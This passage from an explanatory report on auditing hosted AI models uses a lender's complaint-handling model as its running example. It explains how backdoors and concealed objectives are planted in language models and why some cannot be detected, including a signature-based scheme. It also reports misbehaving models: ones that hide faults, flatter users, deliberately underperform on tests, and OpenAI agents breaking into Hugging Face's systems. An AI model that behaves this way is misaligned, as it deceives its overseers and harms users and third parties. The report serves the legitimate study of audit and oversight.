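| The lender changes its policy on late fees | Void for late-fee complaints | Agrees new answers for those complaints and reruns them |
| The lender lets the software issue refunds without approval | Void, because the old tests assumed that a person decides | Tests the new permissions and limits as well as the proposals |
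| A tripwire detects an unexplained change | On hold | Reruns a random sample, then the full set if the sample looks worse |
| The provider changes the layout of its invoices | Still valid | Nothing |

The lender should write these rules before it needs them, because a manager who has already announced a move to a new model will be tempted to call the update minor.

### What testing through the API cannot settle

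Some failures are too rare for any affordable test to find reliably. If a failure affects one complaint in 50,000, a test of 1,140 complaints has about a 2% chance of including it. Handlers' corrections in daily use will gradually add evidence, but only if the handlers notice the failure, and a borrower may have lost money by then.

Testing is even less useful against deliberately hidden behaviour. Suppose a saboteur trained the model to recommend rejection whenever a letter contained a certain three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 requests a second would take about 32 years. The developer might not know about the phrase either. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which planted behaviour of this kind survived standard safety training.

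The lender also can't establish where the training data came from. Even if the model reproduced a passage from a book, the lender couldn't tell from that whether the developer had bought a licence.

A customer can't check how many hidden reasoning tokens it should be billed for. These often outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one, according to research that Zhou and colleagues cite. Suppose the lender is billed for 200 answer tokens and 3,000 hidden tokens per complaint, but 600 of the hidden tokens were never generated. At £10 per million tokens and 200,000 requests a month, the lender would overpay by £1,200 a month. It can count the visible tokens and ask about sudden jumps in the hidden ones, but it would need the provider's cooperation to get cryptographic or hardware proof of the true number.

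## What can be found only with weights, training data or internal records?

A lender that carefully tests a hosted model through its API can learn a lot about the model's refund proposals, but it can't find out where the training data came from or rule out a failure that only a rare phrase triggers. The weights, the training data and the developer's records contain further evidence about both. Researchers disagree about how much of this evidence an auditor needs. In recent experiments, tools that use the weights have often done no better than well-designed questions put to the model.

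### What access to the weights adds

The most direct benefit of having the weights is a better search for failures, such as phrases that get the model to grant a refund it should refuse. The auditor uses gradients to estimate which changes of wording would most increase the chance of a refund, tries the most promising ones, and repeats. This kind of search often produces strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be unlikely to think of.

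Casper and colleagues acknowledge that gradient searches are harder with language than with images. A program can change a pixel slightly, but it has to replace a word with a different word, so gradients are a rougher guide. Some black-box methods, including writing prompts by hand, are competitive with gradient searches. An auditor without a closed model's weights can also run a gradient search on a model with public weights, then try the result on the closed model. Attackers have found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

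An auditor with the weights can also alter the numbers inside the model as it processes a letter, instead of searching for words that cause a wrongful refund. If no small alteration causes one, an unknown phrase is less likely to do so. However, the evidence Casper and colleagues cite for this comes from image models.

These internal numbers can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get by sampling answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a simple program trained on the model's internal numbers can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model is unlikely to be treating them differently. The lender might want the same test for borrowers' ethnicity, but the result would probably be inconclusive. A large model's internal numbers are likely to reflect the ethnicity a name suggests,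 and this wouldn't show that the model uses that information when it proposes a refund.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, can reveal abilities that the model normally refuses to use. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If a model still can't help with a cyberattack after such fine-tuning, the developer's claim that it lacks the ability is more credible. Some providers sell fine-tuning through an API, so this test doesn't always require the weights. The lender would gain little from the test because complaints depend on what the model does now, but regulators have good reason to ask what a thief could do with the weights.

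Deeper access also lets an auditor test the model separately from its filters, as SecureBio did with its variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. Through an ordinary API, the lender sees only their combined result. If a filter hides a fault in the model, the lender may not discover it until the provider changes the filter.

### What the developer's records add

Internal records can help an auditor decide what to test. If they show that the developer trained its model on ratings from an unrepresentative group of people, the auditor could test for that group's biases. If they show that the developer found a weakness and tried to fix it, the auditor could compare the versions before and after. Casper and colleagues add that access to the developer's code saves time, because working out how to fine-tune a model properly can take weeks or months.

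Records can also explain behaviour that outsiders can see but not account for. Cen and Alur describe how, around 2017, Facebook began giving "reactions", such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts in its news feed. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook detected the problem only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Anyone who read the formula in 2017 could at least have questioned the weight given to angry reactions.

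### What the two sides disagree about

Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum because it yields evidence about the model in use. They say an auditor can't determine how a finished model behaves from its training data, training method or design, and they conclude that auditors often don't need access to the whole training process. They add that an auditor can repeat the same black-box test after the developer changes the design, without seeing any trade secrets.

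Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests have gaps, such as being unable to show a developer's intentions, which can matter in law. Cen and Alur would still start with black-box access and ask what each audit needs beyond it, whereas Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit is meant to be rigorous.

Which default is better depends largely on the claim. Cen and Alur express an audit criterion as a function $g$ of the model $f$, and the model passes if $g(f) \le 0$. Two of their examples are

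$$g_1(f) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid G_1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid G_2]\,\right| - \eta, \qquad g_2(f) = \max_{x \in S}\, \ell(f(x), x) - \eta.$$

Under $g_1$, the average refund rates for two groups of borrowers, $G_1$ and $G_2$, must not differ by more than $\eta$. Under $g_2$, the harm $\ell$ from the model's worst answer to any letter in the set $S$ must not exceed $\eta$.

The lender can check $g_1$ by sampling. With 1,000 letters from each group and a refund rate of about 30%, it could estimate the gap to within about four percentage points. Sampling works badly for $g_2$, because the worst answer in the sample may be much less harmful than the worst answer the model could give. Many of the failures that concern Casper and colleagues are of this second kind, and a gradient search helps because it looks for bad cases instead of relying on chance to find them. Cen and Alur's main case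 is New York City's bias audits, which are about selection rates, and they see no clear need for more than black-box access there.

Cen and Alur also show that what an auditor presumes affects how much evidence the auditor gets. A developer has no incentive to hand over more evidence if the auditor presumes that the model complies until somebody proves otherwise, but has a strong incentive if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. A customer can choose the stricter presumption. The lender could treat "this model has no hidden triggers" as unproven, and require a case handler to review every rejection until someone with suitable access gives it a reason to relax that requirement.

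Developers have their own interest in this debate. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether auditors can find a concealed fault. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, trained it further to conceal that objective, and asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. The objective was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training, by exploiting flaws in its scoring. A model like this might write whatever scores well, even if the result is less useful to the person asking.

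Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench*, a later and larger study (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One successful method required the weights. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, and identified the objective by inspecting the features that became active.

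Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that doesn't require the weights. The auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things the model learned to hide when answering as an assistant. The experiment shows that skilled people can find a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to tell how much a tool helped and how much the result depended on the skill of the people using it.

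Other hidden faults have been harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### Which tools find planted faults

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the search many times. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, then made ten guesses at its behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

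With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best three tools were all black-box, and each used a second model to write many varied prompts:

- continuing a piece of raw text, outside the usual chat format (58.0%);
- writing the user's next message (53.2%);
- continuing a reply whose opening words the agent had chosen (51.6%).

The white-box tools did less well. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training in concealment. On models with stronger training in concealment, the agent did slightly worse with them. One tool, which altered the model's internal numbers to make it more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have.

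This doesn't show that customers can do as well through an API. The three best tools control the exact text that reaches the model, whereas a provider's software may add its own chat formatting and refuse requests to continue raw text. The agent also knew that each model had a planted fault, which a real auditor wouldn't know. A more capable agent might also make better use of white-box tools, since in many runs Haiku had the right evidence but didn't recognise what it meant.

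White-box tools are more likely to help when a model doesn't explain its decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. A rule for the lender's complaints might be "reject if the loan is over two years old and the borrower has complained before". They trained a third of the models to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a convincing but false explanation, and a third to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

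When the explanations were true, simply asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, tools based on gradients improved the agent's accuracy by three to five percentage points. Several other white-box methods, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such tool can add:

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^{\star}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^{\star}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

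Here $\mathrm{Acc}^{\star}$ is the best possible accuracy in predicting the model's decision $Y$ on a new case $X$. The agent has seen past decisions $D$ and the model's explanation $V$, and $W$ is the output of the white-box tool. $I$ measures how much the tool's output adds to what the agent could already work out about the decision. If the past decisions and the explanation are enough to work out the rule, $I$ is zero and the tool can't improve the prediction. The lender can observe thousands of decisions instead of ten, so it may be able to work out a simple rule without access to the weights.

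### How far planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may differ from those that arise by accident, so these experiments may be a poor guide to commercial models. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults are easier to find, because training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of it.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects how easily a quirk can be found with white-box tools. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes, using seven training methods that produced each quirk about equally often. With white-box tools, the same quirk was easy to find in some models and almost impossible in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's ordinary training, as might happen by accident, and usually much harder when they trained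 a new model on the answers of one that already had the quirk.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that their written reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's and that their ordinary conversation was worse. After gentler retraining, one white-box tool tended to improve most at revealing the hidden rule in the models that had recovered most. Damage may therefore make a tool look worse than it is, although narrow training may have the opposite effect.

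Wang and colleagues also planted faults that are closer to the lender's concerns. They trained models to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, more aggressive treatment for young patients and lower doses for Asian patients. These biases are realistic, but they were still planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. A 58% success rate in *AuditBench* is therefore a poor estimate of an auditor's chance of finding a real fault in the lender's model.

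### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a planted fault that stays dormant until an input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In the paper's example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company then sells applicants a small change to their forms that guarantees approval.

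The method uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the holder of a secret key.

1. The company creates a secret key for signing and a public key for checking signatures.
2. It adds a check to the model. If some details of an application form a valid signature for the rest, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before.
3. For a paying applicant, the company calculates the signature and hides it in minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

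The bank could test the model on millions of applications and find nothing. To find even one case where the altered model differs from the original, it would have to forge a signature, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. The proof covers any model that sorts inputs into categories, so it firmly limits what black-box audits can detect.

Someone with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for two simple kinds of model, a company can use the agreed training method and data and tamper only with the random numbers that training starts from. An auditor could not detect this even by examining the weights, the training data and those random numbers, assuming that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe.

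This stronger proof doesn't cover today's large language models, and it isn't evidence that reputable developers plant backdoors. White-box inspection can still catch careless sabotage and accidental faults, but an auditor who finds nothing in the weights can't certify that the model has no backdoor.

Controlling how the developer trains the model would provide better protection. An auditor could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the developer followed the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this takes considerably more computation than training alone, and say it suits cases where the company training the model only supplies computing power. It is much harder to apply when the developer also designs the training, as with hosted models. Training the model a little more afterwards may not help, since backdoors based on signatures can survive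 it.

Two later results are more encouraging. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a saboteur who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data, such as a contractor who supplies sample refund decisions. If a model can learn the secret trigger rule from those examples, so can an auditor who repeats the training with as many examples, which means the saboteur cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fit this pattern.

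The auditor would need the weights and enough examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Kaneko notes that having the weights doesn't supply the examples. The lender might be able to help by having case handlers keep every letter that the model rejected for no apparent reason, so that an auditor could look for a common trigger.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that users with only black-box access can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the right answer for $x$ always equalled the right answer for $x + r$ minus the right answer for $r$. A user could choose $r$ at random, ask the model about $x + r$ and $r$, and subtract the second answer from the first, so the model would never see the original input with its trigger. Methods like this depend on the right answers having a convenient mathematical structure,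 which refund decisions almost certainly lack.

### Which questions need the training data

**Bias.** The training data can help explain a gap between groups that the lender's own tests have already found. An auditor might discover that very little of the text came from people writing in a second language. A public summary listing languages and sources could suggest the same explanation, but neither the data nor the summary would prove it. Cen and Alur doubt that strict rules about the contents of training data would generally produce fairer models.

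An auditor checking copyright compliance needs the training data to establish which works the developer copied, and the licences and purchase records to establish whether it had permission. A summary of the data might show that the developer copied heavily from a newspaper's website, which would give the publisher a reason to ask questions.

A summary is more useful when it names a public dataset, because anyone can then examine the data. Casper and colleagues cite two examinations of widely used datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material others had overlooked. A developer may have filtered out such material before training, but outsiders can't check this without the developer's copy of the data or its records.

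**Personal data.** Only someone who can search the training data can tell whether a particular borrower's posts are included. If a summary lists a debt-advice forum, the borrower learns only that their posts might be. To check that the lender's own letters were not used for training, an auditor should search the finished dataset and also examine how data move from the API into training, because a search could miss letters that the developer had summarised or reworded.

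**Test contamination.** Searching the training data for a test's questions is the most direct way to check whether the model could have memorised the answers. A published cut-off date for the training data helps somewhat with tests written later, but Cen and Alur caution that a single date can hide differences between subjects. The lender can avoid most of this problem by testing with its own unpublished complaints, as long as the provider keeps its promise not to train on them.

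### The least access that each purpose needs

One objection to demanding white-box access is that most customers could do very little with the weights. The lender has no staff who study how models work internally, and it would need expensive hardware just to run a large one. In *AuditBench*, the researchers had to filter the output of some white-box tools in several stages before even an AI agent could use it. Each extra copy of the weights would also increase the risk of theft.

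This is a convincing reason not to give weights to every customer, but an auditor can examine them on customers' behalf without receiving a copy. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any test on a model that stays on the developer's computers. The auditor can use every white-box technique they list but can't copy the weights. The auditor could work through a special API or at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Designing an API that is both flexible and secure is still an open problem.

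Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They propose four levels of assurance but don't think the top two are feasible yet. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer.

The table applies this to the lender. A delegate is an auditor or public authority that examines the evidence and reports its conclusions to customers. Whether the delegate is independent is a separate question.

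| Purpose | The lender's question | Least access that suffices | Who needs the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness for use | Do the proposals follow our refund policy? | Black-box, through the lender's own software and with its own complaints | The customer |
| Discrimination | Do some groups get fewer refunds than they should? | Black-box to measure the gap; training data and records to investigate its cause or the developer's intentions | The customer for the gap, a delegate for the rest |
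| Security against hostile letters | Can a complainant trick the model into granting a refund? | Black-box for attacks that complainants are likely to try; white-box for a more thorough search | The customer for likely attacks, a delegate for the search |
| Security of borrowers' data | Who can read the letters, and does the provider delete them? | Outside-the-box: the provider's systems, logs and staff | A delegate |
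| Legality of training data | Did the developer have the right to use the data? | Outside-the-box: the data, licences and records of how the developer got them | A delegate |
| Hidden behaviour | Does the model have a concealed objective or trigger? | White-box access and training records give the best chance, but no level of access can rule out every backdoor | A delegate, with suspicious cases from the customer |

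## How independent is an audit that the developer runs or pays for?

Most people who can examine a hosted model's weights, training data and internal records work for the developer, and most of the others are there at its invitation. Their access makes their findings valuable, but their ties to the developer are a good reason to doubt them. How much to doubt the findings depends on who chose the auditors, who pays them, and what they are allowed to see and publish.

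### The case for internal audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, makes the best-known case for companies auditing their own AI systems. Outside auditors usually arrive after a product's release and can see only what it does. Internal auditors can start during design, read the code and training data, and ask the people who made each decision why.

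In the paper's procedure, the auditors agree on the audit's purpose and the principles they will apply, and identify who is building the system and whom it might harm. They then collect documents from the engineers, test the system, and compare the results with the principles. All this happens before launch, so the company can still decide not to release the system.

An internal auditor might notice in March that nobody has tested a new model on letters in poor English, and have the test run before the model's release in June. An outside auditor who arrived in September could find the same gap, but by then borrowers would have received three months of bad proposals. Internal auditors also don't have to negotiate for access, and they may know more about the model than anyone a customer could hire.

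Internal auditors can stop a release only if management lets them. OpenAI, for example, released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, even though some expert testers had doubts about it. Internal auditors also depend on their employer for pay and promotion, and customers rarely see their reports.

### How a financial auditor would judge the internal team

Under ISA 610, a financial auditing standard, an outside auditor may use the work of a company's internal auditors only if the internal team's position in the company supports its objectivity, its members are competent, and it works in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control.

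An audit team's objectivity depends largely on whom it answers to. Internal auditors can criticise a product launch fairly safely if they report to the board and only the board can dismiss their manager, but a testing team that reports to the executive in charge of the launch can't. People also can't objectively audit their own work, so the researchers who designed a developer's safety tests shouldn't judge whether those tests were adequate.

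Developers would probably do best on competence, at least in judging models, but their staff may know much less about lending or how to gather audit evidence.

A disciplined method requires a plan, written records and a review by somebody else. Under ISA 610, internal checks that lack these are treated as part of the company's ordinary controls, however skilled the people doing them. A developer's evaluation team may be in this position, running excellent tests but keeping no record that would let an auditor work out why it dropped one of them.

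Even if a team meets all three conditions, the outside auditor must repeat some of the team's work and remains solely responsible for the conclusion. The auditor should rely less on the team for work that requires more judgement. For example, deciding whether a model's answer to a distressed borrower was harmful takes much more judgement than counting how many former employees kept their passwords.

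Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit functions too close to the company to provide credible assurance on their own. Most of the safety policies that Stelling and colleagues scored didn't provide for internal auditors. The lender can't apply ISA 610 without seeing the files of the developer's internal audit team, but it can ask who receives the team's reports, whether management can edit them first, and whether the team has ever delayed a release.

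### What changes when companies stop choosing their auditors

An outside auditor is not under the developer's direct control but may still have a strong financial incentive to please it. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where certain polluting factories had to have an environmental audit every year. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, who reported to the state regulator.

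Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator to put about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. Each of these factories got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements (a "back-check"). In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate readings.

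Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the main problem was the incentives rather than a few dishonest firms.

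A simple inequality shows how the reforms changed those incentives. An auditor gains financially from a false clean report if

$$q \times V > b \times L.$$

Suppose a client's future work is worth $V$ = £1 million to an auditor, and an honest bad report raises the chance of losing that client by $q$ = 30 percentage points. A false report has a $b$ = 5% chance of being caught, which would cost the auditor $L$ = £2 million. On average, reporting honestly costs this auditor £300,000 and lying costs £100,000. Assigning auditors at random brings $q$ close to zero, and back-checks raise $b$. A fixed fee that doesn't depend on the findings changes neither if the company still chooses who gets the next contract.

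Brundage and colleagues make the same point about AI. They want payment to be independent of the result, but say this isn't enough if an auditor thinks future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. They call for progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. They also note that other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. If all its clients paid the same, a firm would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it.

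Back-checks would work quite well for AI audits too. If a developer published 400 test results and an inspector repeated 20 of them, chosen at random, the inspector would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one false result if 10% were false, but about 34% if 2% were. The inspector would need the same model version and settings, and the developer controls access to both.

Random assignment is harder for AI audits than it was in Gujarat because so few organisations can do the work. It also worked in Gujarat partly because the law required the audits, whereas an AI developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can usually refuse to take part. The largest difference is that a factory's emissions have a legal limit, and any competent engineer can measure them again. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk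 of losing control of AI. Developers don't make standardised claims that somebody could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An honest auditor with no financial ties to the developer could therefore still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates in the table are theirs, and they stress that these are very uncertain.

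| Level | Time and cost | What auditors get | What they could still miss | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides on purpose | Already feasible in January 2026 |
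| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs and data; decision records; staff from several teams | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; safety-related messages; authority to examine anything | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
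| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

The levels also differ in how much auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and check statistically that the model they are auditing is the one the company has deployed. This check bears directly on the lender's question of whether it is using the model that the developer tested. At AAL-3, auditors verify all the important evidence directly, watch the company make major decisions, and must be paid by someone other than the company.

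In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. OpenAI had given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these testers examined deception and hacking, among other subjects. Such tests can uncover a dangerous ability but reveal relatively little about how the company makes decisions.

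### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Late in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their companies. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit independent evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary, whereas Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

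Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September and said on 15 October that it had admitted a team from the non-profit evaluator METR. On 16 November, OpenAI announced arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares four of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
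|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | METR uses its own funds | Anthropic pays directly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | "Comparable to an employee's" in the original plan; narrower than METR's so far | Selected models, training data and records, for agreed claims and periods | The internal workings of models during training |
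| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Direct conversations planned | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Works alongside OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it; METR can object publicly | Unclear | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear |
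| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | More limited than METR's | Two reports | Will publish some findings, but writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Other ties | Reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk reports; critics point to links with its investors and staff | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

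The Anthropic terms come from the company's update, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements at length, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details of Apollo's access.

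METR and Transluce also have separate assignments at OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model gets rewards for good results), where it can set its own priorities. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after further training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

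METR's position at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. METR's use of its own funds meets a condition that Brundage and colleagues set only for AAL-3, but AAL-3 would also require METR to be able to examine everything it wants, and it can't. Apollo has some of the records and staff contact expected at AAL-2, but it is assessing four agreed claims over four months, so its conclusions will cover much less of the company.

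### What the evaluators can tell the public

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first report on its work inside Anthropic, shows that an honest report can still be hard to check. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

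METR was allowed to disclose that these redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know that much of the evidence is missing, but they can't weigh it themselves. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Clubic says Anthropic's redaction rights are limited to narrow categories that the parties agreed in advance. METR describes a broader right, saying that for this assessment Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". The narrow categories may apply to METR's wider work inside the company, or Anthropic may have a broad right that it promises to use narrowly. Either way, a customer should read the evaluator's own account of the redactions as well as the developer's.

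In May 2026, METR publicly criticised the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research, judging that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, METR thought that a survey of how staff used the model had too small a sample and provided little information about the overall risk. This criticism is better evidence of independence than a promise of editorial freedom, but one critical review can't show how METR would behave if its access were at risk.

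Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a manager had cancelled a test two days before a release, Apollo would need a record of the cancellation or OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence it is least likely to have written down.

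### Objections and replies

The week after Amodei's pledge, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, was among them. The letter asks for:

- evaluators without other significant commercial business with the developer, and without payment that depends on their findings;
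- several evaluators with different expertise, who can say where they disagree;
- publication of methods, findings and terms of access, with redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property;
- protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report;
- access equal to that of the developer's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

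Accenture has the most difficulty meeting the commercial condition. It is investing $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, so it would have a great deal to lose from a dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Pooled funding would be much closer to the Gujarat system, especially if the fund also chose the evaluators. Until then, Accenture is in much the same position as an accountant hired by a provider to write a SOC 2 report, except that the rules for its work are less established.

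Goodfire's independence is also doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks like contract work for OpenAI, because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts somewhat in its favour, but a company that might be for sale has a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer. Goodfire could still help OpenAI by finding faults that OpenAI's staff had missed, but this would not give the public much independent assurance.

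METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. This is a fair question in a field where many experts have worked together, but such ties seem to threaten independence less than a contract that the developer can cancel. METR also keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its researchers who work with the company on other projects.

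OpenAI's critics focus on access. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also said that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She values interviews because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

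OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. This only partly answers the criticism, because Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with anyone not on the list, even if the employee contacted Apollo first. An employee with bad news may not want the company to know about the conversation.

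The teams are also small. METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo's team at OpenAI is the same size. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of procedure behind them. Bank examiners also work for a public authority, and a bank can't choose a different one.

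A Reuters story carried by NDTV reports that experts also worry about developers choosing their own reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI both still make that choice. METR's independent funding removes one source of pressure, but a developer could still decline to invite METR back. That possibility would put pressure on any evaluator that needs access to do its work, even one that receives no fee.

### What the lender gains from these reviews

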